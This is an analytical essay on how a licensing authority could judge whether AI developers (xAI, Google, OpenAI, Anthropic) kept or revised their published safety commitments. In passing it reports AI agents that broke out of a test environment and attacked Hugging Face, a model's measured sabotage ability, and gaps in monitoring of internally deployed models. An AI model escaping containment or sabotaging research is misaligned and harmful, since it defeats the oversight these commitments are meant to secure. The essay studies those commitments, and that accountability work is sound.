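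Paraphrase would have hidden most of these details. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), summarised the promise as one not to develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". That reads like an outside standard because the summary omits that each company chooses its own threshold.

### How firmly the frameworks bind

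Since the thresholds are in the companies' own frameworks, the Seoul promise can only be as precise as those documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks published by December 2025. Nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six contained both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's contained neither. All twelve provided for their own revision.

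METR recorded whether such passages existed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded how much the same twelve companies had committed to. The researchers, from SaferAI, took 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

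Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. The study describes its standard as aspirational, so a low score doesn't mean that a company failed a minimum requirement. A framework that combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, which suggests that companies could commit to a good deal more than they do. The study doesn't establish whether a practice that suits one company would work at another.

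No company scored above 50% for having a clear policy of stopping when safeguards fall short, the criterion closest to the Seoul promise. Four companies scored 50%, including xAI, even though its framework provides only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable". Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their danger thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". None set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

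Some thresholds also depend on what other companies release. Meta's applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so if a rival releases an equally dangerous model, Meta's obligation shrinks even though the text of its policy stays the same. The entry for a promise like this has to include the comparison with other models and, if that comparison changes, the date it changed.

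Stelling and colleagues concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether companies have kept them. A company may be vague in good faith, since nobody yet knows which safeguards will work, but vagueness also helps a company avoid being caught breaking a commitment. An authority could mark each listed commitment as checkable from public documents, checkable from the company's records, or dependent on the company's judgement. It would then know before investigating how many commitments it could resolve.

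The scores themselves should not count in a fitness decision, because they measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. The authors also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

### Which statements count

How developers rank against each other can depend on what an authority counts. Stelling and colleagues assessed only frameworks and scored Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch's scorecard, which covers safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

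Promises to governments and published frameworks belong in any inventory, because the company has put its name to a public text that other people can reasonably plan around. Many of the government promises are too broad to check. A framework may now have legal force, in which case the entry should say from what date.

System cards, the reports that developers publish about the testing and safeguards of particular models, are harder to classify as promises. SaferAI counted them in its 2024 ratings but left them out of the later study. A card may describe what a company did once rather than what it will keep doing. Large companies also publish more cards, and the level of detail varies even between one company's models. Including them in an inventory of promises would put the companies that publish most at a disadvantage, because longer documents give more places to find a commitment. A card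 is better used as evidence of whether the developer kept a promise made elsewhere. The exception is a commitment to future action, such as repeating a test before the next release, which has an action and a trigger like any other promise.

Executives speak for their companies, and legislators and customers may rely on what they say, but much of it promises nothing specific. When the Seoul commitments came out, OpenAI's Anna Makanju said that the company remained "committed to collaborating with other research labs, companies, and governments". No official could establish that OpenAI had failed to do that. Similarly, an executive who supports a law requiring independent audits has not promised to commission one voluntarily. A sensible rule would count an executive's statement only if it commits the company to a specific action and is reliably recorded, for example in a transcript of testimony.

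An authority should also be careful not to treat every stated plan as a promise, because developers would then have good reason to stop explaining their plans. AI Lab Watch asks developers to explain what they intend to do in various situations and to distinguish these plans from binding commitments.

The inventory excludes staff's private remarks, because a voluntary commitment is by definition public. Private remarks are also hard to date and quote accurately, and an engineer usually can't bind the company. In *Questions for labs*, Stein-Perlman thinks it is sometimes fine for AI companies to take somewhat different positions in public and in private when they lobby on policy. An internal message could still be evidence that managers never meant to keep a public promise, but it wouldn't need its own entry. An authority could keep a separate, confidential list of written assurances to regulators,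 which resemble the commitments that nuclear operators make to the NRC.

### Keeping the old text

In July 2026, reviewers for an independent safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). An official who read only the current frameworks would miss promises that had been in force for years. Each version of a framework therefore needs its own entry in the list, with the dates it took effect and ceased to apply.

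The changes can be small. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework and found that the February 2025 text committed the company to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, while the August text said it "may notify" them. The February text was a draft, which belongs in the entry because a company can fairly say that a draft is not yet a promise. Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind, whose framework changed during the same period, clearly justified the weaker wording. Anthropic published extensive reasons when it removed its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026.

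A promise can remain in force after a developer removes it from its website. In early 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted several of its White House commitments from its transparency pages, apparently without notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark then said that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). A government archive still holds the White House's text, which includes a clause saying that the commitments last until regulation arrives. The entry should therefore stay open, with the deletion and Clark's reply noted beside it.

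Anthropic still has a page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, last updated on 23 July 2026. Readers can't tell from the live page how its opening heading has changed. In a copy saved on 28 August 2025, that heading listed only the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and it now also lists a Frontier Compliance Framework.

Volunteers have done much of this archiving, and they can stop. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib* recorded the terms of 48 generative AI services twice a day from September 2023 until 1 December 2025. It began as a project at the Sciences Po law school in France, and volunteers took it over when the research ended. A licensing authority should save its own dated copies and require applicants to file every past version of their frameworks. It should also compare those files with copies held by others, in case an applicant has left out an embarrassing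 version.

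## Establishing whether a promise was broken

Once the list of promises is closed, an official can take each entry and ask five questions in order:

1. Was the commitment in force at the time?
2. What did it require?
3. What did the developer do?
4. If the developer departed from the commitment, did it disclose this, and when?
5. Did the departure matter?

The first three answers decide whether there was a breach. Disclosure and materiality affect only how much the breach should count. If an official confuses whether a breach happened with how much it should count, a company can argue that it kept its promise because no harm followed, and a critic can treat an alarming accident as proof of a breach.

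The second question is usually the hardest to answer. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that, a year after the commitments, Google, Microsoft and Meta all ran the promised schemes for outsiders to report flaws, but the schemes excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch thought that even a scheme with large gaps "arguably complies with the commitment". Meta also admitted that it did not specifically test whether its models could copy themselves, a risk the commitments mention, but said it tested for autonomous hacking, a possible first step towards self-copying. An official would have to decide whether the text allowed that substitute.

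If a promise has two reasonable meanings, the official should work through the remaining questions under both. Sometimes the developer will have kept the promise under both meanings, or broken it under both, and the official won't need to decide which meaning is right.

### xAI's late framework and early breach

Under the Seoul commitments, xAI was due to publish a safety framework by February 2025. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it published a draft that month that "largely consisted of placeholders" and a fuller version in August. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, one of xAI's accusers, but anyone with saved copies of the two documents can check the dates. xAI could argue that the draft met the deadline, but if it had placeholders where the thresholds should have been, it did not contain what the company had promised.

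The August framework set an unusually precise limit. By Gallagher's account, it barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers that had scored 71.9% on MASK. The Information reported that the release violated the policy "according to company documents", and credited AI Lab Watch with noticing. The score therefore seems undisputed.

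xAI replied, as Gallagher reports it, that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. An official would look for an exception of that kind in the August text. Gallagher mentions none, and argues that the danger of losing control is greater when a model acts by itself. Unless the framework contains such an exception, xAI's reply is an argument for a different rule from the one it had published a week earlier.

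xAI gets some credit for recording the score in its own documents. But Stein-Perlman told The Information that the company was breaking its policy and "trying to do so quietly". Materiality is harder to judge, because a high rate of lying on a benchmark does not show that any programmer came to harm. The timing may matter more than the score. Either nobody compared the model with a week-old policy, or somebody did and xAI released it anyway. An authority would want to know which, because the first suggests poor organisation and the second suggests that managers didn't take the policy seriously.

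A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, passed with a score of 49%, one point below the limit, and the file should record that too. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it falls below the limit only if it is the rate of lying.)

### Google's late safety documents

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and labelled it experimental. It published a short model card, a summary of a model's testing and limits, about three weeks later, and more detailed documentation in late April. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting those commitments and that the model had undergone safety checks, including some by outside testers.

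The White House promise of model reports and the Seoul promise of transparency about how companies carry out their frameworks were both in force, but neither set a deadline. The "experimental" label does not help Google much, because anyone could use the model. The parliamentarians read the promises as requiring publication with the release. That is the more natural reading, because a safety report is most useful to people deciding whether to rely on a model, and they start deciding on the day of release. Still, neither promise explicitly requires this timing, so an official could be confident that the documents came late but much less confident that the delay broke a commitment.

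In a later case at Google, the wording of the commitment is clearer than the facts. On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to evaluate any update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and this one seems clearly to qualify.

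When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done "additional safety evaluations". A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher therefore suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

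The passage that Gallagher quotes requires Google to evaluate an update, but not to publish the results. If Google finished the additional evaluations before 12 February, it may have kept this promise but given the public a confusing account of it. If it finished them afterwards, it broke the promise. A licensing authority could settle this by asking for the dated evaluations and the name of the underlying model. It should also ask why the two replies differed, since it could learn more about the company from an inaccurate reply than from a late test.

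### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on this work over the next four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never supplied the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

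The wording of OpenAI's pledge makes a breach harder to establish than the leaders' departure and Fortune's report suggest. The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which is a tiny fraction of what it uses now. It ran for four years, until July 2027, and set no yearly minimum, so OpenAI could in theory still deliver the whole amount before the deadline. An official might reasonably conclude that OpenAI abandoned the pledge when it dissolved the team, but would have to argue for that conclusion.

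In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. He presented this as the earlier promise, but it is different because "safety efforts" could include filtering harmful requests to a chatbot, which is far from the team's original problem. Critics have also loosened the wording. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff in a Hawaii lawsuit wants the company to reinstate a commitment of "20 percent of resources" to alignment and safety research. That could include money and staff, which the 2023 pledge did not mention.

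Outsiders cannot establish whether OpenAI broke this promise. The company's records of how it divided its computing power would settle most of the question, and an authority with the power to demand documents could get them. Until then, the breach remains a credible allegation by people in a position to know, and no court or regulator appears to have examined it.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing condition

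OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, on 5 February 2026. Within days the Midas Project accused the company of launching the model without safeguards that its own framework required. Almost nobody disputes what OpenAI did, but the two sides disagree about whether the framework made a safeguard depend on one condition or two.

The policy at issue is the version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* that took effect in April 2025. It rates models in several areas of danger, and the relevant ratings are "High" and, above it, "Critical". OpenAI committed not to deploy a High model "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". A High rating in cybersecurity triggers several protections. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), one of them guards against the model behaving deceptively or unpredictably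 when OpenAI uses it heavily for its own research. The Midas Project could not find these misalignment safeguards.

In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it had treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI was not certain that the model deserved the rating, but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. It called the safeguards for High models "a necessary precaution", and did not argue that a precautionary rating left them optional.

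Most of those safeguards were in place. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse requests for destructive hacking, monitored conversations for dangerous use, and set up an identity check for customers who often needed advanced hacking help. These measures protect against misuse by customers, but OpenAI had much less protection against misbehaviour by the model inside the company. It monitored internal use only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". OpenAI and its accusers therefore largely agree on the third question.

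In a note in the same document, OpenAI explained why it thought this was enough. It had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous and could give the impression that any internal deployment of a High cyber model needed misalignment safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said it would make this more explicit in future versions.

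OpenAI had a sensible reason for wanting the condition. A model that is good at hacking but loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to copy itself out of the company or sabotage months of research. The company also said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was inclined to do either.

#### What the text supports

OpenAI's own note is the best evidence against its reading. By saying it needed to make the condition "more explicit", OpenAI admitted that readers could miss it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, went further, writing after he read the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion.

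All three were writing after the dispute began, when people had already taken sides. Stein-Perlman's summary of the new framework from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is more valuable. He listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the things a High cyber rating triggers, and he did not mention autonomy when he described the trigger. But he added "probably", which suggests that even a careful reader writing before the dispute did not find the text entirely clear.

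The status of long-range autonomy in the framework also counts against OpenAI, though less decisively. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's April 2025 announcement of the new version, listed long-range autonomy as a "research category", meaning that the company was still developing threat models and tests for it. Ten months later, OpenAI still had no robust test or threshold for it. On OpenAI's reading, the framework made an important safeguard depend on an ability the company could not measure. Companies sometimes write such rules by mistake, but it would be odd for OpenAI to have intended this one.

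#### If OpenAI's reading is right

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the company must still show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy "based on proxy evaluations", and that internal experts had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure, because an earlier and weaker model already led world rankings for completing tasks without help.

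The system card contains evidence both for and against the model having long-range autonomy. In simulated attacks on computer networks, OpenAI found that the model could stay on course through many steps, "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". The American government's AI testing centre found that it was still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the long, multi-stage hacking scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security laboratory. An official could not honestly determine from these results whether the model had long-range autonomy.

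OpenAI breached its framework as the accusers read it. Under the company's own reading, the answer depends on a fact that nobody had measured well. Neither reading clearly vindicates OpenAI, but an official could still find that the breach was not proved.

#### Disclosure and materiality

OpenAI itself disclosed its interpretation on release day, in the document where experts would look for it, which is considerably better than saying nothing. But the safeguard concerned use inside the company, where the system card says GPT-5.3-Codex was already deployed. If OpenAI was using the model heavily before 5 February, the public learned about the missing safeguard only after the risk had begun. The Midas Project also argued that a company that finds its rules unclear should fix them before the release.

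The known consequences in February were minor. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model was much better at sabotage than its predecessors when told to try it, but rarely deceived anyone without being told to. Nobody appears to have traced any harm to the missing safeguards.

In July 2026, agents running on other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The agents had been operating for days without human direction. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, reminded Nolan of OpenAI's February defence and asked, "where are the safeguards now". His question is fair for the July models, which seem to meet both of OpenAI's conditions. But the attack doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex met them in February, and an official should judge that release on what OpenAI knew or could have found out at the time.

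The attack is still relevant to whether the breach was material. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. The disputed safeguards were meant to control dangerous behaviour by a model inside the company, so the promise concerned a serious risk even if breaking it in February did no damage.

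#### No ruling so far

No authority appears to have ruled on the accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex. The accusation could have led to a ruling, because California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January 2026. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident" it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

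The California Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but mainly over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, and alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found. An authority might eventually learn a good deal about OpenAI's conduct in July from a judgment, but the judgment need not settle what one clause meant in February.

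OpenAI could settle what the clause means in future by rewriting it, but that would not change what the old version required. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework.

### Who should bear the cost of unclear wording

Contract law has an old rule for ambiguous terms called *contra proferentem*. If a term has two reasonable meanings and the other evidence doesn't settle which is right, a court prefers the meaning that is worse for whoever wrote it. Courts apply the rule most readily to insurance policies and other standard forms, where the customer had no say in the wording. The rationale is that the drafter could easily have made the term clear, and would profit from writing vaguely if doubts were resolved in its favour.

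A safety framework resembles an insurance policy in that one party, here the developer, writes every word and the people who rely on it cannot negotiate. The developer also decides when to change the framework and knows before anyone else when a model is about to trigger a clause, so it has the best chance to notice a problem and correct it.

The opposite approach is to accept the author's reading if it is reasonable. OpenAI, unlike its critics, knows why it wrote the clause. The analogy with a customer who bought an insurance policy is also imperfect, because nobody paid for the promise. American courts may resolve doubt in favour of the accused when a criminal statute is truly unclear, and an applicant that could lose its business would ask for similar caution.

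American courts have often deferred in this way to government agencies' readings of their own unclear regulations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) the Supreme Court kept that practice but limited it. A court may defer only if the regulation is still ambiguous after the judge has tried all the usual ways of finding its meaning, and only if the agency's reading is reasonable, official, based on its expertise, and carefully considered. A court should not defer to an explanation invented to defend past conduct, or to a new reading that takes people by surprise.

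OpenAI's reading would meet some of those conditions, since it was official, drew on technical expertise and had a plausible purpose. But OpenAI first published it on the day it released the first model to which the clause applied, so it looks like a defence of a decision already taken. The company may well have meant this all along, in which case drafts, emails or training materials from around April 2025 would probably mention autonomy as a condition.

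An authority could interpret unclear wording against the developer that wrote it, unless the developer produces evidence from before the dispute that it understood the text differently. Such evidence should be hard to fabricate, and an honest company should be able to find it fairly easily. The authority should also offer to answer questions about wording before a release, so that a developer that is truly unsure doesn't have to guess.

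This rule should decide only whether a breach took place. A company that misread its own policy in good faith has shown poor drafting, and perhaps poor internal review, but not dishonesty. The authority can reject OpenAI's reading of the clause and still treat the breach as weak evidence about the company's integrity.

The rule is also less suited to jointly written promises. Governments helped to produce the White House and Seoul commitments, so reading those texts strictly against Google would hold one signatory responsible for wording it did not write alone. For such texts, an official should look for the meaning that the signatories and governments most likely shared, and a published clarification would be fairer than a finding of breach.

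### Classing the cases

In the table, high confidence means new documents are unlikely to change the classification. Medium means one missing document could change it, and low means the decisive facts are known only inside the company.

| Case | Classification | Confidence | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's safety framework, August 2025 | Breach: six months late | High | Proof that the February draft already set out the promised thresholds |
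| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Probable breach of a numerical limit | Medium | An exception for specialised models in the August text |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Late disclosure; disputed reading on whether it was a breach | High on the delay, low on a breach | Evidence of when the signatories expected reports to appear |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | Unproven | Low | The dates of Google's additional evaluations |
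| OpenAI's 20% of computing power, July 2023 | Credible allegation of an abandoned pledge | Low | OpenAI's allocation records up to July 2027 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Disputed reading; a breach if the authority reads the clause against its drafter | High on the dispute, medium on a breach | Records from about April 2025 showing that autonomy was a condition |

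## Judging changes to a published commitment

In every case so far, the wording of the promise stayed the same and the question was what the developer did. Developers also change the wording, which can have the same practical effect as breaking the promise. A company that releases a dangerous model without the safeguards it promised has broken its promise, unless it deleted that promise before the release.

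An authority can't treat every revision as a breach, though. All twelve of the frameworks that METR compared provided for their own revision, so readers knew that the company could change them. Developers also wrote the early frameworks with little experience of testing for these dangers, and some of the rules worked badly. For example, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company lengthened the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six in October 2024 because the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequency ahead of quality. Counting that change against Anthropic would punish it for fixing a poor rule.

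Four things can make a revision count against a developer:

- It comes just before the promise would have required something costly, which suggests that the company found the promise inconvenient rather than mistaken.
- The company makes the change silently, so nobody can object or take precautions.
- The change weakens protection and the company puts nothing in its place.
- The company had encouraged people to rely on the promise, and so enjoyed their trust without paying the cost.

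### A new policy can't excuse old conduct

Some companies have tried to apply a revised policy retroactively. A well-known case in American consumer-protection law involved Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics. The company promised in its privacy policy not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In April 2003 it began renting the information to marketers, including the age ranges and sexes of customers' children. In June it rewrote the policy to allow this, and kept renting out information that customers had provided under the old policy.

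The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, brought a case in 2004 and treated these as separate wrongs. It alleged that renting out the data before June made the company's existing promise false, and that applying the new policy to data collected under the old one was unfair even though the new policy described the practice accurately. The FTC also objected that the company had not told customers about the change. Gateway settled without admitting the allegations, so no court ruled on the argument. It gave up the $4,608 it had earned and agreed not to apply material changes to old data without the affected customers' consent. It could still adopt a different policy for data it collected later.

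An AI authority could apply the FTC's distinction by date, judging everything a developer did before a new text took effect against the old text. A later rewrite could then not turn a breach into compliance. Anthropic followed this rule when it updated its policy in October 2024. On its version log, Anthropic (2026) lists several shortfalls from the policy's first year, including a round of evaluations finished three days late and tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The same update extended the evaluation deadline, but Anthropic did not claim that the extension meant the earlier evaluations had been on time.

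A model that is in training when the policy changes is a harder case. If tests on a Friday had shown that the model required a pause, a new policy the following Tuesday could not excuse the company for training it over the weekend. But the new policy would govern what the company did from Tuesday onwards, including whether it released the model. Gateway could at least have asked its customers to consent to the new use of their data. A developer has no practical way to ask everyone its model puts at risk, so the comparison supports a rule about dates more strongly than a duty to obtain consent.

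### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

The most important revision by any developer so far is probably version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. It committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever it could build more capable models before it could meet the safeguards for their level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before 3.0, still opened by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place.

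Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations include the most demanding safeguards, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay only for the most capable models, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its leading rivals have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched |
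| Rivals with weaker safeguards | From October 2024, a possible reason to lower Anthropic's own | The reason why most of the stronger safeguards are now recommendations |
| Theft of model weights by hostile states | Protection required at the highest thresholds | Protection recommended to the industry |
| Help for novices with chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever rivals do |
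| Public account of risk | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models |

Outsiders would find it difficult to check the surviving promises to delay. The promises apply only to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. They also depend on what the company believes about its rivals, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply.

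#### The company's reasons

In a post on the day of the change, Anthropic (2026) explained that its danger thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available.

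Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had mostly turned towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for future models looked very hard for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped to build them while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher safety levels leniently, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

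These are serious reasons, but Anthropic had already considered competition in 2023. In a footnote that year on how to measure risk, it refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own, because that would encourage a "race to the bottom". The main change by 2026 was in its view of how governments and rivals would behave.

Anthropic's evidence that the safeguards might be impossible is also weaker than it looks. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had called the highest of its five security levels for model weights "currently not possible". But the protection that version 3.0 turned into a recommendation is roughly RAND's fourth level. In May 2025 Anthropic had called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", although it had not yet worked out the details of the highest ones.

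#### What replaced the pause

Anthropic introduced two new kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals on security, alignment and safeguards, which the company describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic promises to report whether it meets them, and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it is failing to reach it. On 2 April 2026 it announced that it had met two of these goals. One was to launch some ambitious research projects on security. Launching a project is much easier than finishing it, so meeting this goal was only modest evidence that the Roadmap would work.

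The Risk Reports are a firmer commitment. In each one, Anthropic must assess the overall risk from its models and explain why it decided to go ahead. The report must also cover any unreleased model that the company uses for large-scale research without human direction. The public would otherwise hear little about such models. But outside review is required only under narrow conditions, which none of Anthropic's models met in February.

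Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, found that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing mitigations, including the ASL-3 protections, but had weakened its promise to add stronger ones later. They first reacted negatively to the rewrite, but came to think that admitting the constraints was better than keeping a promise the company would not follow in practice. They also accepted Anthropic's point that the old policy gave it a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

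Even so, Williams and Freund thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that releases a model after promising to pause faces a scandal, but one that releases a model after publishing a report that admits high risk probably faces a milder reaction. They were less troubled by this than other critics, partly because they had never really expected Anthropic to pause.

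#### Whether the promise was about to bind

Anthropic published Version 3.0 before there was any public sign that it would have to pause, and said it was acting before it reached the higher levels. The timing was closer for one smaller requirement in the old policy. If a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

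On 10 February Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Version 3.0 removed the threshold, kept only a higher one, and moved the duty to argue for a model's safety into the recommendations for the industry.

This looks bad, but crossing the junior-researcher threshold would not by itself have stopped Anthropic. It would have needed ASL-3 security, which it said it already had, and the written case. It had also just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which overlapped with part of that case. An authority should ask for the test results of every model Anthropic was training on 24 February. If one of them had already reached a level that required a pause, the revision would look much worse.

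### How firmly Anthropic had promised to pause

Critics of version 3.0 say Anthropic betrayed the trust of people who had taken the pause commitment seriously. Some recall employees telling them privately more than once that the policy required the company to stop in certain circumstances and that outsiders should hold it to this. An authority can't easily check private conversations, and the employees may have gone further than the company would have approved.

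Anthropic's public statements are enough to support the critics without those conversations. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that it expected its main requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints", and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company stressed that it was adopting its policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect". Anthropic singled out this promise when describing its policy to a government, so it should have expected people to rely on it.

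Anthropic replies that it always reserved the right to revise its policy. It warned in the first version that the testing procedure "can and likely will be amended over time". It also required its board to approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, describes the old pause commitments as "implied", according to Williams and Freund.

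The document used the words "commit to pause", so "implied" seems too weak. But the right to revise is a good answer to the charge of breach. Nothing public shows that Anthropic skipped its own process or broke the pause promise before replacing it.

It is a less convincing answer to the complaint about reliance, because in 2023 Anthropic said it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test. It could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic did not claim in 2026 that such an emergency had occurred.

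The second version, in October 2024, gave readers more warning. A footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then press the American government for regulation. Anyone who read the footnote knew that the promise depended partly on rivals, so an authority should give more weight to reliance on the promise before October 2024 than after. But most people don't read footnotes, and the company still called the policy a public commitment on its first page. Williams and Freund concluded that Anthropic had given the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

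### Two smaller changes in 2025

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated that standard. The standard is meant to make it very difficult for criminals and other attackers outside government to steal a model's weights. The earlier wording excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning expert employees working for a foreign government. The new wording also excluded sophisticated employees acting for themselves or anybody else, and less skilled employees working for a state.

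Anthropic called this a "minor revision" to a footnote and published both the change and its reasons. It argued that the main danger from a model that can help novices build biological weapons is that many people will use it without safeguards. It said this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that only a few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because an employee who stole the weights could post them online for everyone.

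An authority would want to know whether Anthropic could have met the old wording on 22 May, which only internal security assessments could show. If so, the amendment was probably the tidying-up the company described. Otherwise, the company adjusted its standard to fit the security it had.
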